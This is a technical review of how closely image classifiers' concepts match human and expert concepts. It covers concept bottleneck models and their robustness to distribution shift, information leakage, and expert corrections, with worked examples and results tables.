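Other measures compare a model with people without naming any concepts. In representational similarity analysis, researchers ask people how alike each pair of images is, or compare people's brain activity for the two images. They then compute the distance between the model's activations for each pair and correlate the two sets of values (4,950 pairs for a hundred images).

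*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) points out that this method does not show which features a system uses for its task. For example, if the images show a robin and a sparrow against the sky and a bus on a road, a network that uses only backgrounds would put the two birds close together and the bus far away, just as people do.

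Qian and colleagues instead find the axis in each observer's activity that best separates two categories, then correlate the images' positions along the two observers' axes. This focuses the comparison on information that could help with the task. But the researchers fit the axis themselves, so the network may not use it.

Error consistency compares only answers. It measures whether a model and a person fail on the same images more often than their accuracies would lead one to expect. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa,

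κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose a model and a person each get 80 of 100 images right. Independent errors would give p_e = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they share 10 of their 20 errors, both are right on 70 images and both are wrong on 10, so p_o = 0.80 and κ = 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38.

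Kappa is undefined if both observers are always right. Qian and colleagues add that it can be sensitive to the observers' accuracies and, for brain recordings, to how researchers convert activity into answers. It also doesn't show what caused an error. For example, a person and a network may both miss a cow on a beach, the person because the cow is tiny and the network because there is no grass.

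### Confusions in a human hierarchy

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely a model's confusions follow human concepts. For example, confusing an oak with a maple seems more human than confusing an elephant with a mushroom. The method places the model's possible answers in a human hierarchy, such as oak and maple under "tree", and adds up the model's probabilities for the answers under each concept. It then calculates how much the model's uncertainty, measured as the entropy H = −Σ p log p, falls from each level to the more general one above it.

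Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is 0.95, using natural logarithms. If all three answers are trees, "tree" gets a probability of 1 and the entropy falls to 0. If they belong to three different groups, the entropy stays at 0.95. If only the first two share a group, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy falls to 0.50.

Boggust and colleagues tested an image classifier with 100 classes in 20 groups. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping these classes as "people" removed 74% of the model's uncertainty. The model settled on a single class or group in nearly half of its decisions, and these accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. But they include every case in which the model was confident in one class, and confident answers tend to be right anyway, so the result may not be evidence that human-like confusions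 go with accuracy.

The hierarchy can also differ from what people find similar. This test's hierarchy puts sharks with fish and whales with aquatic mammals, so a model that confuses them counts as misaligned, although people might confuse them too in such small pictures. Because the method uses only output probabilities, it can't show whether a model groups trees by their leaves or by the sky behind them.

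### The ceiling set by disagreement among experts

People disagree with one another, which limits how closely any model can match them. Suppose two radiologists' ratings of bone spurs have a correlation of 0.64, and each rating is the true value plus an independent error of the same typical size. A model that predicted the true values perfectly would have a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8 with either radiologist's ratings. A model with a correlation of 0.6 would reach 0.6/0.8 = 75% of that maximum.

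Qian and colleagues use similar reasoning to correct for noise in brain recordings. On their measure, two monkeys had a similarity of 0.57 to each other, and 43 image networks had an average similarity of 0.29 to the monkeys. For the networks' average, 0.57 is therefore a better benchmark than 1.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists human ceilings for several tests. For error consistency on distorted images, kappa between people is about 0.39, so the invented model above, at 0.38, would be almost as consistent with a person as another person is. When people judge which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original, the ceiling is 83%.

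For many expert concepts, nobody knows the highest agreement with human labels that a model could be expected to reach. In the knee dataset, two radiologists rated the arthritis grade and the narrowing of the joint space, and a third helped settle certain disagreements. Only one radiologist rated each of the other eight concepts, so we can't use those labels to measure how closely radiologists agree.

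| Measure | Data needed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | Concept outputs and expert labels for new inputs | Agreement |
| Linear probe | Activations and concept labels | Encoding |
| TCAV | Examples with and without the concept, inputs from one class, and gradients | Reliance on small changes, if the vector stands for the right concept |
| ICON | Activations, and labels for many concepts at once | Encoding, adjusted for correlated concepts; a clue to reliance in the final layers |
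| Representational similarity | Activations, and human judgements or brain recordings for the same inputs | Overall agreement, without naming concepts |
| Error consistency | Answers from the model and from people on the same inputs | Agreement in errors only |
| Abstraction alignment | Output probabilities and a human hierarchy | Agreement in confusions only |

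## Do concept bottleneck models lose less accuracy when data change?

Concept bottleneck models directly test the design claim because they predict the label from their concepts alone. How well those concepts match the experts' concepts depends partly on how the model learns its two parts, g and f.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In an independent bottleneck, g learns to predict the concepts from the image, while f separately learns to predict the label from the true concept values. Only when the model is in use does f receive g's predictions. In a sequential bottleneck, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can adjust to g's usual mistakes. In a joint bottleneck, both learn at once by minimising

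Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ],

where L_Y is the loss for errors in the label, L_C is the loss for errors in a concept, i runs over the training examples and j over the concepts.

The weight λ sets how much concept errors count in the total loss. Suppose encoding extra information about the label in g would lower the label loss by 0.10 but raise the concept loss by 0.30. With λ = 1, the total loss would rise by 0.20, so training would push against this change. With λ = 0.1, the total loss would fall by 0.07, so training would push towards it. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows very large, it becomes a sequential bottleneck.

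On the bird photographs, the joint bottleneck (with λ = 0.01) misclassified 19.9% of birds, compared with 24.0% for the independent version and 24.3% for the sequential one. Letting the model adjust its concepts to suit the task recovered some accuracy. On the knee X-rays, where λ was 1, all three versions did slightly better than the plain network. When the team lowered λ to 0.01 there, replacing the joint model's predicted concepts with the true values made its grades slightly less accurate, so its concepts no longer quite matched the radiologists'.

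### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds to test bottlenecks under a shift. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. For training, they paired each of the 200 species with one randomly chosen type of background, so all the robins might be against the sky. For the test, they shuffled these pairings, so the robins might all be on grassy plains.

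The plain network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, the sequential bottleneck 49.6%, and the joint and independent bottlenecks 48.2% each. The plain network had been the most accurate of the four on ordinary photographs. These are error rates after the backgrounds changed, so measuring how much accuracy each model lost would also require its error on birds with their training backgrounds.

The result fits Koh and colleagues' argument that a background predicts a species better than it predicts a concept that several species share. Suppose all 200 species are equally common, 20 of them have red wings, and in training a forest path appears in every image of one red-winged species and in no other images. The forest path then has a correlation of 1 with that species but only about 0.21 with red wings.

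The protection is incomplete, though. Every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so a network that recognised all 200 kinds of place could still work out every concept. To do that for red wings, it would have to learn 20 unrelated kinds of place, which is probably harder than learning what a red wing looks like. The bottlenecks may have done some of this anyway. Their concept error was about 7%, compared with about 3% on ordinary photographs. (Pasted birds may also just be harder to recognise.)

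The team called this a toy experiment and warned against assuming that "an arbitrary set of concepts" would make a model more robust. They wrote that whether a bottleneck helps depends on the concepts and on how the data change.

Later work has rarely tested this. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on bottlenecks and found that evaluations mostly measure task accuracy, concept accuracy or the effect of correcting concepts. When discussing robustness, they describe one method for distribution shifts and two for noisy or uncertain concepts. They also found no standard benchmarks for how well bottlenecks ground and use their concepts, although SUB, a set of synthetic bird images, varies classes and concepts in a controlled way.

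### Concepts proposed by language models

The original bottlenecks needed people to label concepts in the training images. Many newer ones avoid this with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or a phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and places matching images and phrases close together. A language model can then propose a concept such as "floppy ears", and the similarity between the phrase's embedding and the image's embedding serves as the concept score. With a linear layer on top, the whole model is

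f(x) = W C φ(x) + b,

where φ(x) is the image's embedding, each row of C is the direction of one concept, W holds the weights from concepts to labels, and b is a constant for each label.

An ordinary linear classifier on the same embedding has one unrestricted matrix in place of WC, so it can represent every rule the bottleneck can. The bottleneck can only exclude rules that use directions outside the listed concepts, which helps after a shift if the shortcut is one of those rules.

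In *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar studied how the choice of concepts affects this and derived a formula for the trade-off between short and long concept lists. One step of the proof doesn't hold in general, because it replaces the pseudoinverse of a matrix product with a product of pseudoinverses, but the trade-off is easy to check in a simple case. If the label depends linearly on 50 listed concepts and there is no noise, 50 varied examples are enough to learn the rule, while a classifier on a 512-number embedding may need 512. If the list leaves out something the label depends on, adding examples won't remove the resulting error.

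Their second result concerns shortcuts. If z₁, …, z_k are the directions of irrelevant factors such as "indoor" and "outdoor", the bias they cause in a classifier using a single concept c is proportional to the length of the vector (⟨c, z₁⟩, …, ⟨c, z_k⟩). The inner product ⟨c, z⟩ is zero when the two directions are at right angles. A classifier using a concept with inner products of 0.3 and 0.4 would therefore have five times as much bias as one using a concept with inner products of 0.1 and 0.

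In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's experiments, GPT-4 proposed concepts and a program kept those that lowered the estimated error on held-out training data. That filter can't detect shortcuts, since a concept such as "sofa" also lowers the error if most of the cats in the data are indoors. For a test with indoor cats and outdoor dogs, they therefore checked by hand that the list contained no concepts about the surroundings. They varied the share of outdoor cats and indoor dogs from 0 to 13% of the 1,700 training images. The concept model beat the ordinary classifier by the widest margin when there were the fewest of these exceptions.

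They also compared the two on twelve tasks from MetaShift, a collection that groups photographs by context. In one task, the classifiers learned to tell cats from dogs and then had to recognise dogs near shelves. The concept model did better on all twelve, usually by more than 10 percentage points. But each test set contained only one of the two classes, so a classifier biased towards "dog" for any reason would have scored well on the dog images.

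In another test, both classifiers learned from 750 CIFAR-10 images and then classified ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. The concept model was right 78.8% of the time and the ordinary classifier 70.4%. Part of this gain may come from the small training set rather than the shift, because on three other collections with no shift, the concept model did better than the ordinary classifier when training images were scarce and worse when they were plentiful.

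### When the list contains the shortcut

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) got less favourable results in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*. They tested three kinds of bottleneck on top of CLIP-style models. The first, a post-hoc bottleneck, finds a direction in a finished network for each concept in a general-purpose list, then trains only the final layer. The second learns whichever directions most improve accuracy, so these need not match anything a person would name. The third uses concepts proposed by GPT-3. They compared these bottlenecks with a linear probe, here meaning an ordinary linear classifier trained to predict the label, and a zero-shot classifier, which matches images to class names without further training.

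The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over classes, before and after each shift. Waterbirds is a two-class version of the bird task in which waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, corrupted images | Waterbirds, changed backgrounds | MetaShift, changed contexts | Tumour slides, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 91.2 → 66.7 | 82.6 → 61.1 | 95.7 → 94.7 | 77.7 → 84.6 |
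| Linear probe | 93.3 → 84.1 | 97.4 → 54.1 | 97.3 → 80.4 | 92.1 → 93.7 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 92.6 → 82.6 | 97.8 → 32.0 | 97.9 → 84.5 | 89.1 → 89.7 |
| Bottleneck with learned directions | 96.3 → 89.8 | 98.8 → 45.0 | 97.2 → 90.5 | 97.0 → 95.0 |
| Bottleneck with GPT-3 concepts | 95.2 → 81.2 | 98.8 → 46.2 | 98.0 → 83.7 | 94.2 → 91.8 |

On Waterbirds, all three bottlenecks were more accurate than the linear probe before the shift but less accurate after it. Their accuracy fell below 50%, worse than random guessing between two classes. On MetaShift, every bottleneck lost less accuracy than the probe. On three of the four datasets, the bottleneck with learned directions was the most accurate after the shift. It also tended to be more accurate before the shift. However, its results are hard to attribute to human concepts.

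The post-hoc bottleneck probably collapsed on Waterbirds because of its concept list. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) point out in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* that none of the concepts distinguished waterbirds from landbirds well. The general-purpose list did include "beach", "sea" and "forest", which people recognise as easily as a beak. Such a list excludes the right rule and keeps the background shortcut, whereas the hand-checked list for cats and dogs did the opposite.

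### Adding a path around the concepts

One kind of side channel for missing concepts is a residual path, a second classifier r that sees the whole embedding and corrects the bottleneck's errors. The model becomes

f(x) = W C φ(x) + b + r(φ(x)).

This can raise ID accuracy, but it also lets the model use every direction the bottleneck excluded. If most landbirds in the training data are in forests, r can correct the bottleneck's errors on some landbirds by detecting trees. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar suggest penalising r for carrying information about concepts that shouldn't influence the answer, but someone must name those concepts first.

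De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *V-CEM*, found a similar trade-off in concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers that also draws on the original input. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, one such model reached 64.5% ID accuracy, close to the 64.7% of an unrestricted network, while the better of two plain bottlenecks reached 51.0%. The team then mixed random noise into the inputs and corrected the models' concept errors. The corrections still changed the plain bottlenecks' answers, but they had very little effect on the concept embedding model's answers because the noisy input still affected them. This test measures how well people can correct a model after a shift, not how accurate the model is without corrections.

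### Adapting the bottleneck after a shift

Choi and colleagues designed CONDA to adapt a bottleneck to a new setting using unlabelled images from that setting. It gives each image a provisional label from either the zero-shot classifier or the linear probe, whichever is more confident. It then adjusts the concept directions so that each class's concept scores resemble those from training, and refits the final layer to the provisional labels. It also adds a few new directions to make up for concepts missing from the list. CONDA needs the means and covariances of each class's concept scores from training, but not the training images.

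When the team tried these steps separately, adjusting the concept directions helped most with corrupted images, and refitting the final layer helped most with changed backgrounds. This fits the idea that corruption disrupts the concept detectors, while a new background causes errors because the final layer gives too much weight to the surroundings.

CONDA raised the post-hoc bottleneck's accuracy on Waterbirds from 32.0% to 60.7%, and the other two bottlenecks reached 61.1% and 62.7%. The zero-shot classifier had already scored 61.1% without concepts, so much of the improvement probably came from the provisional labels. CONDA lowered accuracy where the bottleneck already outperformed the classifiers that supplied those labels. For the bottleneck with learned directions, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 85.1% on corrupted images and from 95.0% to 92.5% on tumour slides.

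### Removing the shortcuts by hand

Enouen and Galhotra asked people to find the shortcuts instead. Their method, CBDebug, has a person mark which of a trained bottleneck model's concepts should not affect its answer, then retrains the model to rely on them less.

They measured success mainly by worst-group accuracy. This divides the test images into groups by label and shortcut, and reports the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that looked only at the background would be right for 95% of these images but have a worst-group accuracy of zero. (Choi and colleagues use the same term for the lowest accuracy on any class, so their figures are not comparable.)

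Six computer science students marked the concepts in two kinds of bottleneck. In PIP-Net, each concept is a recurring type of image patch, which the students judged from examples. In the post-hoc bottleneck, each concept is a word or phrase. Enouen and Galhotra had added some likely shortcuts to this bottleneck's list and told the students so. GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, also marked the post-hoc concepts.

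CBDebug then records how strongly each marked concept scores in every training image and pairs those scores with the image's label. It makes a second dataset by shuffling the labels, which breaks any link between the two. A classifier estimates η, the probability that a given pair came from the shuffled data, and the image receives the weight

u = η / (1 − η).

A waterbird on land is rare in the real data but less rare after shuffling. If its η is 0.9, it gets a weight of 9 in retraining. A waterbird on water with an η of 0.4 gets a weight of two thirds. With one student's markings, the average weights were 7.1 for waterbirds on land and 2.9 for landbirds on water. Completely removing the link between bird and background would require average weights of about 14.7 and 5.2, so the marked concepts seem to have captured the background only partly.

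CBDebug also blends pictures of marked concepts into images that have low weights. For example, it might add bamboo to a photograph of a waterbird on water and keep the label "waterbird". It then retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, except for ISIC, a collection of skin lesion images. ISIC has seven possible shortcuts, such as rulers and ink, which create too many groups for that measure, so its figures are AUROCs multiplied by 100. On CelebA, the task is to tell blonde hair from dark hair, and the shortcut is the person's sex.

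| Bottleneck and who marked the concepts | Dataset | Original | Marked concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | Reweighting only | Full CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, students | Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 74.2 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, students | MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc, students | Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 55.6 | 51.9 |
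| Post-hoc, students | MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| Post-hoc, GPT-3.5 | Waterbirds | 25.8 | 2.5 | 38.0 | 61.9 | 58.3 |
| Post-hoc, GPT-3.5 | MetaShift | 84.5 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 84.1 | 87.5 |
| Post-hoc, GPT-3.5 | CelebA | 8.7 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| Post-hoc, GPT-3.5 | ISIC | 39.3 | 41.7 | 37.7 | 52.6 | 58.0 |

CBDebug improved on the original model in every row, though some results varied a lot between runs. The 51.9% on Waterbirds, for instance, has a standard deviation of 16.2 points. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7% as accuracy on the worst group rose.

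ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that penalises PIP-Net for responding to marked patches, barely changed worst-group accuracy, leaving it at 71.6% on Waterbirds and 52.4% on MetaShift. Learning from Failure, which requires no marking, reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. CBDebug beat Learning from Failure by 1.3 points on MetaShift, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

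Deleting the marked concepts makes a model's concept list look more like an expert's, but it lowered accuracy in five of the six results for post-hoc models. Those models used only about 10 to 30 concepts, and Enouen and Galhotra suspect that they had relied on the shortcut and made little use of the useful concepts. Ordinary retraining could bring the shortcut back through other concepts. On Waterbirds, "water" and "bamboo" replaced concepts such as "beach" and "forest", and on MetaShift "bedroom" replaced "bookcase".

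The students also disagreed about which concepts to remove. Pairs who marked the same PIP-Net model agreed 97.9% of the time on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift, but for the post-hoc bottleneck, agreement was only 51.4% and 44.8%. Retraining still helped on average, but the markings can hardly be treated as an expert consensus. All the datasets also had known shortcuts. CBDebug can reduce reliance on a shortcut only if it appears among the model's concepts and someone marks it, and it doesn't directly handle a concept that is misleading for one class but useful for another.

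Reweighting alone beat the full method in three of the eight rows, so the concepts may help mainly by identifying training images that break the usual pattern. The concepts left after retraining support this. On CelebA, the post-hoc model's top five concepts for dark hair after CBDebug were "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house". Few people would judge hair colour by granite or houses, yet the model's worst-group accuracy had risen by more than 40 points.

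## Can a model predict the concepts well and still use other cues?

The final layer of a bottleneck usually receives a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, such as 0.83 for "bone spur", rather than a yes or a no. Concept accuracy normally counts any score above 0.5 as a yes. Scores can therefore differ in ways that the final layer can use without affecting concept accuracy.

### How a concept score carries extra information

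Suppose 50 of 100 patients have bone spurs. Of these, 40 have severe arthritis and 10 have mild arthritis. Of the 50 without spurs, 10 have severe arthritis and 40 have mild arthritis. Someone who knows only which patients have spurs does best by answering "severe" for those with spurs and "mild" for the rest, which is right for 80 of the 100.

Now suppose a network gives a score of 0.83 to the severe patients with spurs, 0.79 to the mild patients with spurs, and 0.20 to everyone else. Its concept predictions are all correct, so its concept accuracy, F1 score and AUROC are perfect. But a final layer that predicts "severe" whenever the score is above 0.81 is right for 90 patients, including all 50 with spurs and the 40 mild ones without. The difference between 0.79 and 0.83 must reflect something in the X-ray other than the presence of spurs. It could be a narrowed joint, which a radiologist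 would also consider, or a metal token from a hospital that treats severe cases.

Leakage is the amount by which a model's accuracy using its predicted concepts exceeds the best accuracy possible using the true ones. Here it is 10 points. A more general definition uses mutual information, I, which measures in bits how much information one variable carries about another. A concept leaks information about the label if I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y), where Ĉ is the score, C the true concept and Y the label. In the example, the true concept carries 0.28 bits of information about the label and the score carries 0.64.

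A score can also reveal more about a different concept than the true labels would, for example if the "bone spur" score varies with joint space. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) takes the distinction between these two forms from earlier work, including *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). Since real scores are continuous and may consist of many numbers, researchers can only estimate these quantities.

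### The first tests for leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, trained bottlenecks with only one concept each on the knee X-rays. They compared these bottlenecks with a model that predicted the arthritis grade from the radiologists' label for the same concept. Averaged over the ten concepts, the error was 0.69 for the model given the true label and 0.47 for joint bottlenecks, which learn the concept and the grade together. A joint bottleneck with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, only slightly lower than the average with one concept.

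The independent bottlenecks, whose final layer learns from true concepts, had an average error of 0.68, and the sequential ones 0.64. With all ten true labels, the error fell to 0.16, far below that of any bottleneck. A comparison using all ten labels would therefore not have revealed the leakage, because errors in the predicted concepts can reduce accuracy more than leakage increases it.

Joint training can reward leakage, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found it even when the concept detectors were trained first, without the task labels. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network to predict the concepts "is 4" and "is 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining digit, so their true values could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, given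 only the first network's two concept scores, classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

This happens because a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. A 9 might get 0.02 for "is 4" and a 0 might get 0.001, because a 9 looks more like a 4. Both scores mean no, but the difference between them also helps separate odd from even.

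Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove these differences but would not fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture more about the digits than one might expect. Each concept splits the images into two groups, and enough splits together narrow down which image the network was given.

In another of their tests, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. If those two have the same sign, they determine the label. Otherwise the label depends on the missing number, so the best possible AUROC from the true concepts is 0.875. The joint bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two scores leaked information about the missing number, predicting its sign with an AUROC of about 0.75.

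### When the detector reads the wrong thing

A concept detector can also use a shortcut without any leakage. Suppose the training images contained a metal token exactly when the patient had spurs. A detector that detected only the token would match the true concept perfectly on the training data and carry no extra information about the label. Even if the final layer applied the radiologists' rule, the model would still fail at a hospital whose images had no tokens.

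Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, to check whether models were using the wrong cues to predict concepts. For the concept "wing pattern" the maps highlighted the whole bird, and for "leg colour" they did not highlight the leg. The team suspected existing saliency methods might not suit concept bottleneck models, so the maps are weak evidence by themselves.

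*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested the detectors more directly by changing one attribute of a bird and leaving the rest alone. Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when prompted for one with a yellow crown. The team therefore generated two images at once, one of a blue jay and one of another bird with a yellow crown. At each step they averaged the generator's predictions wherever the two were similar, and they gradually reduced this averaging as the images took shape. A vision-language model and human checkers then removed the failures, leaving 38,400 images that cover 33 species and 768 pairings of species and attribute.

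The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two numeric columns cover the 17 attributes found both in the images and on the bottlenecks' usual concept list.

| Model | Detects the new attribute | Does not report the old one | Concept accuracy on ordinary test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8 | 51.6 | 96.7 |
| Joint bottleneck | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.9 |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4 | 100.0 | 79.4 |
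| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 81.3 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 82.5 |

The independent bottleneck had almost perfect concept accuracy on ordinary photographs. On the altered birds, it detected the new attribute less than half the time, and in nearly half of the images it predicted an attribute that was no longer there. Bader and colleagues conclude that such models infer the concepts from the species. A model that recognised a blue jay and predicted the usual attributes of that species would do very well on ordinary blue jays, but on an altered one it would miss the new attribute and predict the one that had been removed.

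A low score in the first column can also come from a general tendency to answer "absent", as it does for the separate networks. Averaging the first two columns corrects for this. The concept embedding model then scores 66%, people score 95%, and the other three models score between 44% and 50%, no better than chance. The concept embedding model could therefore detect the attributes to some extent, although its concept accuracy on ordinary photographs was about 15 points lower than that of the plain bottlenecks.

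The figures on ordinary photographs are misleading partly because they are based on one list of attributes per species. Annotators' labels for individual photographs agreed with the species' list only 57.5% of the time for the 17 shared attributes, and 82.5% of the time across all the concepts. The best bottlenecks matched the lists 97% of the time, more often than people looking at the photographs did, so part of their accuracy must come from recognizing the species.

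The altered birds are also synthetic, which could account for some of the errors. But Bader and colleagues chose species that an ordinary bird classifier recognised in all 20 unaltered synthetic images, and people had little trouble with the altered images. CLIP-type models, which many newer bottlenecks depend on, also struggled. When they had to choose one attribute from a group such as crown colours, they picked the bird's new attribute in 39–47% of images and its old one in 18–27%. People picked the new attribute in 92% of images, and guessing would pick it in 9%.

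### Why correcting the concepts may not help

Both faults would matter less if an expert could correct them while using the model. A radiologist may still see a bone spur in a noisy X-ray that confuses the network, and correcting the network's prediction of that concept should then correct the grade. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that such corrections often fail in the models that are most accurate on ordinary data.

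The models were trained on a random quarter of the usual bird concepts, then tested on photographs with random dark and bright specks added. The table gives species accuracy in per cent, before and after every predicted concept was replaced with its true value. Hybrid bottlenecks add free, unlabelled values alongside the concepts, and IntCEM is a concept embedding model trained to respond well to corrections.

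| Model | Concept AUROC, clean images | Clean, no corrections | Noisy, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain joint bottleneck | 0.88 | 56.5 | 5.4 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| Hybrid bottleneck | 0.89 | 72.1 | 4.8 | 87.5 | 24.3 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.89 | 74.4 | 6.8 | 92.1 | 44.6 |
| IntCEM | 0.88 | 72.6 | 8.0 | 96.1 | 78.0 |
| MixCEM | 0.87 | 74.6 | 11.6 | 96.6 | 90.4 |

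In the plain bottleneck, correcting a concept replaces its whole score with a fixed value. Once someone has corrected every concept, the final layer receives the same numbers whether the photograph is clean or noisy, so the accuracy is the same. The short concept list limits the plain bottleneck's accuracy to 79.6%.

In the other models, extra information from the image still reaches the final layer after a correction. In a concept embedding model, for example, correcting "red wing" to "yes" selects the vector for "red wing present", but the network computes that vector from the image. Noise pushes the vector outside the range the final layer was trained on, and the final layer then makes errors even though all the concepts are right. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

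Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each concept's vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image. For a concept that is present, the vector is

c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p̂)) r⁺(x),

where c̄⁺ is the fixed part, r⁺(x) the part computed from the image, p̂ the predicted probability of the concept and H(p̂) its entropy in bits. A similar formula applies when the concept is absent. Entropy is highest when the model is least certain. If p̂ is 0.95, the entropy is 0.29 and the image-dependent part keeps 71% of its strength. If p̂ is 0.6, the entropy is 0.97 and it keeps only 3%. The noisy photographs made the concept predictions less certain, so the extra information faded when it was most likely to mislead.

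To prepare MixCEM to work without the image-dependent parts, training sometimes removes them at random and penalizes errors the model makes when it has only the true concepts and the fixed parts. On a set of animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts, accuracy on noisy images after all the concepts were corrected was 83.7% for MixCEM, 69.6% for a plain bottleneck and 35.5% for a concept embedding model.

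These gains depend on someone supplying the right concepts. MixCEM identified only 11.6% of the noisy birds without corrections, and 40.7% with 40% of the concept groups corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also note that MixCEM may fail if a shift makes a concept unrecognisable to the expert. Judging from the formula, confident errors could be another weakness. A detector that confidently reports a blue crown on a yellow-crowned jay has low entropy, so the misleading information would pass through almost undiminished.

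On TravelingBirds, where the background changes, ProbCBM, a model that uses only fixed vectors, was more accurate than MixCEM with the full concept list and no corrections. With an incomplete list, MixCEM beat the other models in the comparison.

### The case for some leakage

By 2026 researchers usually thought that bottlenecks should leak as little as possible. Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on leakage poisoning, disagrees. Experts can rarely list every concept that matters, let alone label each one in thousands of images, and a model restricted to the listed concepts can't use any information they leave out.

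Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing "benign leakage", which must meet two conditions. Sufficiency means the extra part of the representation holds all the label information that the listed concepts lack. Localisation means the information about each listed concept stays in the part that changes when that concept is corrected. A jointly trained bottleneck whose "bone spur" score also encodes joint space would violate localisation, because correcting the score would erase the information about joint space.

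To encourage sufficiency and localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty, L_int, equal to the model's error on the label when all the concepts are set to their true values. Computing it takes only one more pass through the final layer. The argument for localisation is weaker than the one for sufficiency because it relies on the assumptions that networks tend to learn simple solutions and that using the corrected concepts directly is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

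The main test used 22 bird concepts. A hybrid bottleneck with these concepts, 500 free values and a strong L_int penalty classified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck. Their concept AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.937 and 0.939. The two models also weighted the concepts similarly. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, about as many as two independent bottlenecks with different random seeds (4.5). Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

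This is good evidence that a leaky model can use the listed concepts much as a non-leaky one does, but weaker evidence about what the 500 free values contain, since many small weights can add up to a large effect. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts shortcut learning as a legitimate concern, on the grounds that it affects neural networks in general. But for a model that has to work at a new hospital, the value of the extra 26 points depends on whether they come from anatomy or from the original hospital's equipment.

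### Compressing the concepts

Others have tried to squeeze the extra information out. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, train the network to maximise

I(Z;Ĉ) + I(Ĉ;Y) − β I(X;Ĉ),

where X is the image, Z the network's internal representation and β the strength of the penalty. The last term discourages the predicted concepts from carrying more about the image than they need, while the others keep them informative.

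They report less leakage and more effective corrections, often with higher accuracy. One version raised the accuracy of a joint bottleneck from 70.8% to 72.7% on the birds and from 79.7% to 85.0% on the aPY dataset. The results were mixed on animal photographs.

But the penalty depends on the amount of information, whatever its source. In the bone spur example, splitting "yes" into 0.79 and 0.83 adds 0.36 bits about the X-ray and the same 0.36 bits about the label. Unless β is above 1, the last two terms together reward the split, even if it reflects the metal token. Compression should work best at removing details that don't help predict the label in training, but a shortcut does help predict it. If the concept list is incomplete, a larger β would also remove useful information about the missing concepts.

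### Harm from correcting only some concepts

The conditions for benign leakage are also too weak. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., October 2026) proves that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly holds. The proof uses squared error, which has no upper limit, so it shows that severe harm is possible but gives little indication of how common it is.

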